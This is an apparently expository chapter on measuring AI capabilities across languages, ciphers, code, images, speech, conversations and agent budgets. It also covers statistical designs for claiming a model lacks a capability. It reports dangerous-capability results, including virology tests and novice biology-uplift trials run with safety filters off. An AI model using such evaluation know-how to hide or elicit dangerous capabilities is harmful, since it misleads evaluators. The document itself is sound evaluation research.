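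Models still have trouble with less familiar rules. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on ten cipher puzzles in August 2026. Some puzzles used multi-step formulas, and some answers contained deliberate spelling mistakes so that models couldn't guess them. Average accuracy was between 50 and 60 percent. However, the models had no tools, and a model with a programming tool could decode any shift cipher with a few lines of code. A correct answer also counted as wrong if the model added an explanation, which Anthropic's models often did.

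A cipher can also hide the clue a model needs to retrieve the right knowledge. A model that knows a lot about Italian can't use that knowledge if it doesn't recognize the text as Italian. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026), Gemma 4 could identify 64 percent of 127 languages from sample text, but none of them when the text was in cipher.

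### Code, formal notation and answer formats

Code is a more familiar format, since models see a lot of it in training. Suppose a bakery makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70. To ask how many are left, an evaluator could

- put the question in prose;
- give the model an unfinished Python function to complete, then run it;
- give the model a finished program and ask what it would print.

When a computer runs the program, the model has to set up the calculation but doesn't have to carry it out. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the model breaks the problem into small pieces of code, which software called an interpreter then runs. *CoT-RAG* (2025) cites results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Two methods of reasoning in prose averaged 46.6 and 42.3 percent, while writing Python for an interpreter to run averaged 64.2 percent. These figures come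 from older models, and the methods differed in more than the format.

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, chained pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. Writing code generally helped models solve these pairs, and it helped small models most. Testing only in prose may therefore underestimate a small model more than it would a large one.

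To predict what a program will do, a model must carry out every step itself. In *TREAT* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 scored 87.8 percent at predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, while several older or smaller models often scored below 50 percent. A model may be able to write a program that it cannot trace reliably, so tests of writing programs and tests of tracing them are not interchangeable.

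*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why code might help. A method can be explained in English in more ways than it can be written as a program, so a model reasoning in code faces less irrelevant variation. Under the paper's simplified assumptions, reasoning in code is never worse than reasoning in English. But *CoT-RAG* notes that code prompts work poorly for general reasoning outside mathematics. Code suits tests of calculation or computer security, but it is probably a poor format for testing whether a model can give practical laboratory advice.

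Formal notation can remove the familiar words from a problem without changing its logic. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 planning tasks in a language that lists the objects, the permitted actions and the goal. They then replaced every name, such as "truck" or "drive", with a random string. This change does not affect conventional planning software. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

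| Model | Meaningful names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Someone who saw only the random strings would have concluded that GPT-4.1 couldn't solve any of these tasks. The performance of stronger models dropped much less, and in one kind of puzzle Gemini 3 Pro solved more tasks with random strings (39 instead of 35).

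The choice of replacement words or symbols also matters. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports that ordinary dictionary words confused models more than random strings did, probably because the words' usual meanings conflicted with the rules of the game. The splitting of unfamiliar symbols into several tokens is not the main cause of the difficulty. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), GPT-4o-mini scored 8.4 percent on programs whose keywords were replaced with letters from an ancient script, and 7.0 percent when each replacement symbol was a single token.

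Success on a disguised task can mislead too. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized well-known puzzles from their structure alone. *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (2025) reports that models could solve old public coding problems under far heavier garbling than new ones, which suggests that they were recalling the old problems instead of reading them.

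The required answer format can also hide a capability. Chen and colleagues tried a prompt that made models choose a strategy before decoding. With this prompt, o3-mini put its answers in the wrong format, and its score fell from 98.4 to 24.6 percent. The drop was much smaller at the model's lowest reasoning setting, where it scored 72.2 percent. An evaluator who assumed more reasoning always gives a better measurement would have picked the worst setting. Evaluators can avoid the formatting problem by letting the model answer freely and extracting the answer afterward.

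### Separating decoding failure from inability

An evaluator can find out where a failure comes from by running three tests:

1. Ask the model only to decode the input, and record the success rate $d$.
2. Give the model the task in plain text, and record the success rate $t$.
3. Give the model the encoded task, and record the success rate $c$.

If the two parts don't affect each other, the expected value of $c$ is $d \times t$. Hosseini and colleagues used this comparison for their pairs of mathematics problems, and called the difference $\Delta = c - d \times t$ the reasoning gap. The comparison works equally well for decoding followed by a task. Here are four invented results, in percent, assuming 500 trials of each test.

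| Decoding alone | Task in plain text | Expected together | Observed together | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 60 | 57 | 56 | The encoding makes little difference |
| 30 | 60 | 18 | 17 | Decoding errors account for the drop |
| 95 | 60 | 57 | 20 | The model can do both parts, but not in one go |
| 95 | 0 | 0 | 15 | The encoding brings out a capability that plain text does not |

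With this many trials, chance alone could produce a difference of about four to six points between the expected and observed rates.

The most important case for a claim of absence is when the model fails every trial, both in plain text and in the encoding. Suppose it fails all 300 encoded trials. If it can decode 95 percent of inputs in that encoding, it decoded the task in about 285 trials and still failed. If it can decode only 2 percent, it decoded the task in about six. The other 294 failures show only that the model couldn't decode the input, so they should not count as evidence that it lacks the capability.

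The product rule depends on two assumptions that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out. The model must do each part as well in combination as it does alone, and success at one part must be independent of success at the other. The second assumption fails if the inputs that are easy to decode are also the ones that are easy to solve. If a model can both decode and solve half the inputs and can do neither with the rest, $d$ and $t$ are both 50 percent. Their product is 25 percent, but the model solves 50 percent of the encoded tasks.

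The rule also fails when the model gets repeated attempts. Suppose that on each attempt it has a 50 percent chance of decoding the input and a 50 percent chance of solving the task. Over two attempts, it has a 75 percent chance of doing each at least once, and the product of these chances is 56 percent. But the model completes the encoded task only if it does both in the same attempt, and the chance of this happening at least once in two attempts is 44 percent. The evaluator should therefore compare success rates for single attempts.

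Models often do worse at combined tasks than the product of their success rates on the separate steps predicts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) asked three small models questions such as the capital of Hamlet's country. They correctly answered 19 or 20 of the 20 questions at each separate step, but only 11 to 14 of the combined questions. A typical mistake was to stop halfway and answer "Denmark". Bad grading can produce a similar gap. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), models solved every step but failed the combined problem in 33 to 48 percent of the groups of mathematics problems. A review attributed 22 to 29 percent of these cases to errors in grading or answer format.

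If the model can decode the text and can do the task, but can't do both together, the evaluator can ask it to write out the decoded text before starting on the task. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), o4-mini's success rate on planning tasks with disguised names rose from 60 to 98 percent when it first translated the names back into meaningful ones. With a table, the evaluator can likewise check that the model reads the right row and column before asking for a conclusion that depends on them.

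The decoding test has to use text like that in the real task. Models decode predictable text better, so testing with everyday sentences would overstate how well the model decodes a task full of technical terms. But requiring a perfect transcript may be too strict if the model could do the task with a few letters wrong.

A good score on an encoded task doesn't prove that the model decoded anything. *Rashid* (2026) asked a model to decipher texts and then translate them, with word meanings and sample translations in the prompt. The model scored 36 on a measure of overlap with the correct translation, compared with 61 for the same languages without a cipher. But it usually guessed the hidden language wrong and relied on the word meanings in the prompt. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) controlled for this by comparing reversible word substitutions with irreversible ones, which can't be decoded. Models did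 better with the reversible version on all four datasets, but only slightly, so most of their success probably didn't depend on decoding.

### Whether to test rare encodings

The main argument for trying rare encodings is that evaluators rarely know every format in the training data. If training tied a capability to one format, tests in other formats could miss it completely. Encoded tests are also easy to produce, because a short program can convert thousands of prompts without the translation errors that affect tests in other languages.

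The number of possible encodings is unlimited, and models understand the rare ones poorly, so an evaluator would learn little from most trials about whether the model can do the task. The clearest gains so far have come from familiar formats such as numbers and code. If a model gets a rare encoding right only by translating it into English first, the encoding gives a user nothing that plain English wouldn't.

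Fine-tuning weakens the case further. Someone who can train the model can teach it a code that didn't exist when the evaluator ran the tests, so no list of encodings can be complete. *All Code, No Thought* covered 28 ciphers and found that models reason better in ciphers that are more common in training data, and that fine-tuning improves this ability only slowly. A user who can fine-tune the model would usually do better to train it on the task directly, and an evaluator worried about such users should do the same.

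A reasonable compromise is to test thoroughly in the formats that specialists use, such as program code for computer security or chemical notation for chemistry. For rare encodings, the evaluator can start with a small decoding test and go further only if the model passes. This screening could miss a model that responds to a format without being able to decode it on request. Developers are better placed to catch this, because they can search their training data for unusual formats and test those first.

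## Testing with images, speech, conversations and agents

People can type a whole problem in one message, but they can also photograph it, read it aloud, talk it through with the model or hand it to an agent. When a problem can be written down, models usually do at least as well with typed text as with an image or a recording, so a good text test detects most of what they can do in other media. It can still miss capabilities that depend on seeing or hearing something, or that appear only after many steps or with a human partner.

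### The same problem as text and as an image

*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,887 problems in mathematics, science, graph algorithms and chess, each presented as a picture and in at least one text version with the same information. Claude 3 Opus did 28.7 points worse with pictures, GPT-4 Turbo 18.7 points worse and Gemini Pro 14.9. When the task was to count the corners in a line graph, GPT-4 Turbo was right 6 percent of the time when given the graph and 96 percent when given the function as code. But it was better at judging whether a curve was convex from a picture (75 percent) than from a formula (66 percent).

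Newer models read images of text much better than older ones, but small changes in layout can still sharply lower their scores. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as typed text and as images of that text. The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems that four of the models solved.

| Model | Typed text | Whole prompt as an image | Problem as an image, instruction typed | Image transcribed first, then solved as text |
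|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 |

Any way of presenting the images would have made at least one of these models look much weaker than it is. Most of the models wrote far shorter answers to images, by a factor of 8.6 to 85, and skipped the working. Misreading the images was not the main cause of the weaker results. Fu and colleagues had noticed the same pattern two years earlier in models they had told to reason step by step.

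Accuracy also varied by up to 38 points depending on the font. Handwriting lowered it the most, even though two models that Sun and colleagues checked could transcribe it with few errors. Most models did better with images than with text when the pages came from real research papers, perhaps because models see many such pages in training. GPT-5.2 answered 77 percent of questions about the papers correctly from page images and 52 percent from text.

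Pictures of objects are harder for models than pictures of words. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced an average of 4.6 words or phrases in each of 1,516 multiple-choice questions with generated pictures, such as a picture of playing cards for the word "cards". All 42 models did worse, by between 4.2 and 47.4 points. Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5. Some of the loss may come from unclear pictures, since two people who looked at a sample identified only about 90 percent of them correctly. The choice of questions also affected the loss, which grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points for Gemini 3 Flash when the researchers used a different model to select the questions.

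A model sometimes fails a problem given as text but solves it as an image. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on questions given as text, as an image and as a mixture, and analyzed the questions whose text the model could transcribe perfectly. Of the questions it solved in at least one form, GPT-5-mini failed 8.7 percent in another, while Phi-4, a small model, failed 82.3 percent. On one set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 solved 76.5 percent as text and 85.9 percent in at least one form. Part of that gain comes from having more attempts, as it does when trying several languages.

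An evaluator who tests with images should report the resolution, the font, which parts of the prompt were images, and whether the model transcribed them first.

### The same problem as speech

The largest gaps between text and speech scores come from comparing different models. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 scored 74.8 percent on competition mathematics in text, while OpenAI's voice model, GPT-realtime, scored 6.1 percent on the same problems read aloud. But GPT-realtime has to start talking almost immediately and may also be a weaker reasoner, so the gap is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would do if it could take audio input.

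*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) isolates the effect of the medium better, because it gave each model the same conversations as transcripts and as audio. It used 354 conversations in ten languages and counted a reply as a success only if it met every requirement. Muse-Spark 1.2 had the highest success rate of the six models on transcripts, at 64.0 percent, and the lowest on audio, at 32.4 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 63.0 to 54.4 percent, and Qwen3.8 Omni only from 60.9 to 60.2 percent. Muse-Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more when transcripts replaced the audio of the user's earlier messages than when a transcript replaced only the latest one, so much of their difficulty was in using what the user had said earlier.

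Other tests also found that some strong models do about as well from audio as from transcripts. In *IHBench* (2026), six Gemini models completed tasks equally well from both, while nine configurations of open-weight models did about 8 points worse from audio. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.588 from audio and 0.589 from transcripts on the reasoning tasks in *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026).

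An average gap between text and speech scores can hide a complete failure on one kind of task. In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026), two smaller models did no better than chance on spoken puzzles about who was lying, although one of them solved 91.6 percent of the same puzzles in text. On most other tasks the gap was under 8 points. The two models scored 16 and 24 points higher on the spoken puzzles when they first listed the people involved.

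The report also needs to state which voices and background noise were used. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on customer-service calls. Adding a variety of accents reduced the success rate of xAI's agent by 38 percent relative to clean audio and hardly affected Google's.

### Problems that have no text version

All these comparisons need a text version of the problem, and some problems don't have one. Suppose a beginner's experiment has failed, and the only clue is a faint smear in the corner of a photograph. The beginner might not notice the smear, but an expert describing the photograph would mention it, which gives away part of the answer. Giving the model the expert's description therefore tests whether it can explain the smear but not whether it can spot it.

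Fu and colleagues tried using GPT-4 to describe scientific diagrams. Its descriptions often contained reasoning and outside knowledge that made the questions easier, so one of the researchers wrote the descriptions by hand.

The Virology Capabilities Test shows how much a text-only evaluation can leave out. Of the 279 questions in the version released in July 2026, 172 need an image. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the correct statements and no others. Choosing at random would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,000 with ten, so lucky guesses matter much less than on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

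Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for the 107 questions that need no image. The company's open-weight model, Beam, got 52.0 percent right, and the best of the 13 models, GLM-5.2, got 56.4. Human experts scored 21.1 percent. The models' scores are high enough to show that they have a good deal of practical virology knowledge. Scores near zero would not have been evidence about the 62 percent of the test that uses images. Those questions are relevant even to a model that accepts only text, because a user could have another model describe the images.

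Transcripts also leave out information, such as the speaker's tone and other sounds. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports results on 2,420 reasoning questions where sounds could help with the answer. Two models scored 34.3 and 26.9 points higher with the recording than with text alone, although part of the difference came from how they formatted their answers.

### How a conversation changes the score

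People often explain what they want a little at a time. Someone might ask for a dinner menu, then mention that there will be six guests, then that one of them can't eat nuts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated conversations like this for six kinds of writing and programming tasks, and compared the results with those from giving the model all the instructions at once. The 15 models did 39 percent worse on average in conversation according to the paper's abstract, but 35 percent worse according to one of its charts. Once a model went wrong, it usually failed to recover.

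Most of the drop came from lower reliability. The models' ability in their better runs fell much less, so a user who restarts the conversation, or puts everything learned so far into one new message, may recover most of the model's ability. An evaluator who runs each conversation only once could easily miss this.

Two papers from 2026 also suggest that the capability is still there. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misunderstand what the user wants, and they reduced the drop considerably by addressing the misunderstanding. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to answer in conversation as they would if they had received all the information at once, which brought the models to 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. Chen, Wu and Leskovec write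 that even frontier models still do worse in conversation, but it is unclear how large the drop is for the strongest ones.

Conversation can also raise a score, because the user can supply information that nobody had at the start. For example, if a user runs the model's program and pastes in the error message, the model may then be able to fix a mistake it couldn't otherwise have detected. A fair test of what users could achieve has to include such feedback.

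Evaluators often have another model play the user, which is cheap and repeatable but adds a source of error. Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 failed calls and attributed 79 to 90 percent of the failures to the agent and the rest to other causes. A capable agent can fail because the simulated user misstates an order number, for example. A simulated user may also be less persistent than a real one, or less able to tell when an answer is wrong.

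The report on a conversation test should state the maximum number of turns, who or what played the user, what that user knew, and whether the user could restart the conversation.

### Trials with human partners

A human partner can make up for a model's weaknesses. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a trial in which 573 consultants attempted data science tasks outside their own skills. ChatGPT could not solve these tasks alone. Consultants who used it still scored higher than those who didn't, though not as high as professional data scientists. Testing only the model would have missed this benefit.

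In biology, trials have found large gains on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and design problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly, and their accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent with only the internet, while experts without models scored 22.2 percent. Novices with models kept improving over time on most tests, so a shorter trial would have found a smaller benefit.

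The models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2 percent, and novices with models scored 25.3. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where novices with models scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1. But a few participants found questions from that test online, so the comparison is less reliable. Trials with novices therefore can't replace tests of the model alone.

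Laboratory work gave a much less clear result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial with 153 novices whose main finding CSIS reported. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Of those with models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with just the internet. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A model can evidently answer expert questions well without making a beginner competent in the laboratory.

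The trial had only four successes in one group and five in the other, so it couldn't rule out a substantial benefit. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Novices with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The trial was still far more informative than the two earlier laboratory trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which had eight and ten participants.

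The result may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' chats and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Sixty percent of the participants given access to models uploaded images, which a text-only test would not have covered.

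Anyone relying on a trial like this needs to know how experienced the participants were, how much training and time they had, which models they used and whether filters blocked any answers. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using models and turned off the safety filters. These steps make poor prompting and blocked answers less likely explanations for the result, but don't rule them out.

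### Tools, memory and several models

The evaluator chooses an agent's tools, and an agent that must do long calculations without a programming tool may fail even though it can correctly specify what to calculate.

Long runs also produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software around the model has to shorten or summarize earlier material. If the summary drops a password or file name that the agent needs later, the run may fail for that reason alone.

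Some systems divide the work between several models. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 work out the answers to spoken questions while a faster model turned its reasoning into short replies. The pair did better than ordinary voice models but much worse than GPT-5 did in text, and dividing the work introduced new errors. Adding models can therefore hide a capability as well as reveal one, so evaluators should also test the strongest model by itself.

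### When the budget runs out

Every run has a limit, which may be set in tokens, messages, hours or money. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on cybersecurity and some other hard tasks keep rising well past the budgets that evaluators usually allow. But when Lin and colleagues gave voice models longer to think, they saw almost no improvement.

Suppose an agent can always complete a task but needs three hours. If the evaluator stops every run after two and a half hours, the agent will fail every time. Running the test 1,000 times instead of ten would only make the wrong conclusion, that the agent can't do the task, look more secure.

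Evaluators also have to decide how to count attempts that reach a time or message limit. Reflection AI gave Beam ten biology design problems to solve on a computer, with three attempts at each and a limit of 800 messages and 2.5 hours per attempt. Beam completed 28 of the 30 attempts and passed 23. The other two ran out of time after Beam repeatedly misused its tools. The company excluded them, which gave a success rate of 82.1 percent. Counting them as failures would have given 76.7 percent.

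The choice made little difference there because Beam could clearly do the task. It would matter much more for a claim that a model lacks a capability. If 28 attempts had run out of time and the other two had failed, leaving out the unfinished ones would reduce the evidence to two trials. Counting all 30 as failures would be reasonable only for a claim about what the model can do in 2.5 hours.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients leave a study early. Their standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which Hong and colleagues used to track how many novices had finished each task as the weeks went by. For an agent, it estimates the probability of success within a budget $b$:

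$$F(b) = 1 - \prod_{t_i \le b}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is a time at which at least one run succeeds, $d_i$ is the number of runs that succeed at $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that had neither succeeded nor been cut off before $t_i$. Runs that give up still count toward $n_i$, since they have not succeeded.

For example, an evaluator starts ten runs with a limit of 150 minutes. One succeeds after 30 minutes, another after 60 and a third after 120. A server fault cuts off two others after 90 minutes, and the remaining five never succeed. The estimated success rate is

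$$1 - \frac{9}{10} \times \frac{8}{9} \times \frac{5}{6} = \frac{1}{3}$$

or about 33 percent. Counting the two interrupted runs as failures would give 30 percent, and leaving them out would give 37.5. The method assumes that the interrupted runs were as likely to succeed as the others, which is plausible for a server fault but not for runs that someone stopped because they were going badly.

Plotting $F(b)$ against the budget shows whether the success rate was still rising when the test ended. If no run succeeds, the line stays at zero even if the agent needed only slightly more time, so the evaluator should look at how far the runs got. If the agent was still making progress at the limit, it needs a longer test. If it had spent the last hour repeating the same mistake, more time would probably help less, though a different prompt or a better tool might help.

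The report should list the agent's tools and internet access, the number of models involved and how the software shortened earlier material. It should give the limits for each run and describe what happened to runs that reached them. Tests of voice agents need limits on time as well as tokens. In *μ-Bench* (2026), a task ends after 1,800 seconds of simulated time or 600 seconds of silence on both sides, so a failure means the agent didn't finish within a half-hour call.

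## Choosing which inputs to test on a limited budget

Language, format, medium and conversation can each change a model's score, and a user can combine them freely. Imagine an evaluator who wants to cover

- eight languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Welsh);
- three formats (plain prose, program code and a table);
- two media (typed text and an image);
- two conversation set-ups (everything in one message, or details spread over several).

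These settings form 8 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations, or cells. If the evaluator can run only 300 trials, testing every cell allows about three trials in each.

A smaller design starts from a baseline, here plain English prose typed in a single message, and changes one factor at a time. The baseline, seven more languages, two more formats, one more medium and one more conversation set-up make 12 channels, and each can have 25 trials. The results are easy to interpret, because if the model succeeds only in the Russian channel, the language is the likely reason. But the design never combines two changes, so it would miss a capability that appears only in Russian program code.

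### Covering every pair or triple of settings

Software testers have the same difficulty with programs that have many options, and they often use a covering array. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) defines a covering array of strength $t$ as a list of tests in which every combination of settings for any $t$ factors appears at least once. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 combinations, but Colbourn gives a list of 13 tests that includes every combination of any three switches.

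The list must be at least as long as the product of the $t$ largest numbers of settings. Covering every pair in the example takes at least 8 × 3 = 24 cells, because each combination of language and format needs its own cell. Covering every triple takes at least 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 cells, and both minimums are achievable here. *Mixed covering arrays of strength three with few factors* (2011) determined the size of the smallest list that covers every triple, for all cases with three or four factors.

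In a 24-cell design, Hindi might appear as prose typed in one message, as code in an image over several messages, and as a typed table over several messages. Those three cells pair Hindi with every format, both media and both set-ups. The table compares the designs, each with 300 trials. The example has 72 possible pairs of settings and 140 possible triples.

| Design | Cells | Trials per cell | Pairs covered | Triples covered |
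|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 12 | 25 | 39 | 37 |
| Every pair | 24 | 12 or 13 | 72 | at most 84 |
| Every triple | 48 | 6 or 7 | 72 | 140 |
| Full grid | 96 | 3 or 4 | 72 | 140 |

Using fewer cells does not give each pair more trials. Russian code gets 12 or 13 trials in all three of the larger designs, whether they are in one cell or spread over four. The smaller designs mainly save preparation, since someone has to translate, draw and check the material for every cell.

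The case for stopping at pairs or triples comes from studies of software bugs. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analyzed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97 percent of the flaws. One or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70 percent of the failures in an early web browser and a web server, and no failure in any of the studies needed more than six. A program with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, has $10^{20}$ combinations, but the researchers estimated that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs.

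This may not carry over well to capabilities. A bug usually appears whenever its conditions are met, whatever the other settings are, but a model's success is more easily prevented by another setting. For example, a model that can do the task in Russian code but reads images badly may fail every trial if the only cell with Russian code presents it as an image. Success also depends on chance, so a model that succeeds one time in ten with Russian code would fail all 12 trials 28 percent of the time.

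The order of messages can also matter in a conversation, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. There are versions of the method for sequences. Chandrasekaran, Freeman and colleagues used one in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* to reorder the options in multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, and found numerous weaknesses with relatively few tests. But they were looking for failures in a model that could already answer many of the questions, which is easier than looking for a rare success.

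Covering arrays can also leave out the simplest channels. A capability that needs Welsh, plain prose, typed text and a single message depends on all four factors, so a covering array for pairs may not include that combination. The 12-channel design gives it 25 trials, and the full grid gives it three or four. Most departures from plain typed text lower a model's score, so combining several will often make the task even harder. This favors the 12-channel design as the main test, to which the evaluator can add a few combinations that specialists would use, such as program code with Russian comments.

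Covering an interaction does not measure how often it leads to success. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that combinatorial testing rests on set theory, whereas machine learning traditionally uses probability. The statement "we tested every pair" can be true after one trial of each pair, and it has no confidence level.

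### Deciding how much each channel counts

A claim about the model's average success rate needs a weight for every channel. The evaluator could base the weights on expected use, expected misuse or suspected weak spots, or could weight every channel equally. Suppose the model succeeds in 20 percent of trials in the Russian channel and never in the other 11. The averages below use invented but plausible weights.

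| Basis for the weights | Weight of the Russian channel | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected use | 2% | 0.4% |
| Expected misuse | 10% | 2.0% |
| Suspected weak spots | 30% | 6.0% |
| Equal weight | 8.3% | 1.7% |

If the threshold rate is 1 percent, the same model counts as lacking the capability on the first basis but not on the others.

Developers have the best data for weights based on expected use, because they can count how often people write in each language. These weights suit questions about accidents, such as how often ordinary users will come across dangerous material, but they are a poor guide to deliberate misuse.

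Weighting inputs by expected misuse fits most claims of absence better, but there is little evidence to base the weights on. Known cases come mostly from people who got caught, and a new model may attract different people. The weights would also change once people learned what worked. If only Russian prompts worked, people who wanted the capability would switch to Russian, and its weight would approach 100 percent.

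Giving extra weight to suspected weak spots is a good way to find a capability quickly. However, the resulting average doesn't describe any real group of users. It also depends on the evaluator's guesses about where the weak spots are, so a low average is reassuring only if those guesses were reasonable.

Equal weights need no data and are easy for others to check, but they depend on how the evaluator divides inputs into channels. Splitting Chinese into simplified and traditional characters would double its weight without changing anything about the model or its users. An evaluator can also weight channels equally without noticing, for example by reporting "5 successes in 300 trials" from the 12-channel design.

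Evaluators can use separate tests for some of these questions. In ARIA, a program of the US standards agency NIST, model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, red-teaming probes malicious use, and field testing looks at realistic use, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. A claim that a model lacks a capability on every channel doesn't require evaluators to choose weights for the channels. For claims about misuse, this is a strong reason to report each channel separately and treat any average as secondary.

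### Random, stratified and adaptive selection

After setting the weights, the evaluator has to choose the inputs. In simple random sampling, each trial is a fresh draw from the whole population, with probabilities equal to the weights. The results then support a confidence statement about the average, even if the population is far too large to list. But rare channels may get no trials. If Welsh makes up 0.1 percent of the population, 300 random trials have a 74 percent chance of including none in Welsh. Even with equal weights on all 96 cells, 300 trials would probably miss about four of them.

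Stratified sampling fixes the number of trials in each group, or stratum, and draws at random within it. The 12-channel design is stratified if the 25 tasks in each channel are drawn at random from a larger pool. The evaluator can then draw a statistical conclusion about each channel and also estimate the weighted average from the observed success rates. Because the weights are applied only after the trials are run, the evaluator can use the same 300 trials with all four sets of weights. The evaluator cannot use those trials to draw statistical conclusions about the 84 cells that the design leaves out.

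The sample of tasks matters as much as the choice of channels. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. Running one task 25 times in Welsh measures how reliably the model does that task in Welsh, but reveals little about other tasks.

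Giving every stratum the same number of trials isn't always most efficient. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for AI evaluation, offers two other rules. One makes the number of trials in a stratum proportional to its size. The other, Neyman allocation, makes it proportional to $N_h\sigma_h$, where $N_h$ is the size of the stratum and $\sigma_h$ is how much the scores within it vary, as estimated from a cheaper automatic measure. If two strata are the same size, Neyman allocation gives more trials to the one whose scores vary more.

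Neyman allocation can work very badly in a test for absence. If the model fails every trial in a small pilot, the estimated variation is zero everywhere and the rule gives no guidance. If the only success is in Russian, the rule assigns all remaining trials to Russian. Efficiency gains can also be modest. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) used stratification to decide which AI outputs people should review, and found that it reduced the number of reviews by at most 12.9 percent in the case where automatic ratings differed most in quality. For a claim of absence, the main benefit of strata is that every listed channel gets tested, so giving each stratum the same number of trials is a sensible default.

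The usual error formulas are also unreliable when all the results are identical. If all 25 trials in a channel fail, the observed variation is zero, so a simple standard error would also be zero, which would imply certainty. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a stratified test of models, uses intervals that keep some width even when the predictions in a stratum don't vary. Each interval holds for its own cell, which is weaker than a guarantee that covers all the cells at once.

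In adaptive search, the evaluator uses earlier results to choose the next input. A person or another model might notice that an answer in Russian was nearly right, then try several variations of that input. If the model has the capability, this will usually find it in far fewer trials than random sampling. But if the search finds nothing, the failed inputs may all be variations on the same bad idea, and the evaluator can't attach a confidence level to the result in the usual way because the inputs weren't drawn from the population with known probabilities.

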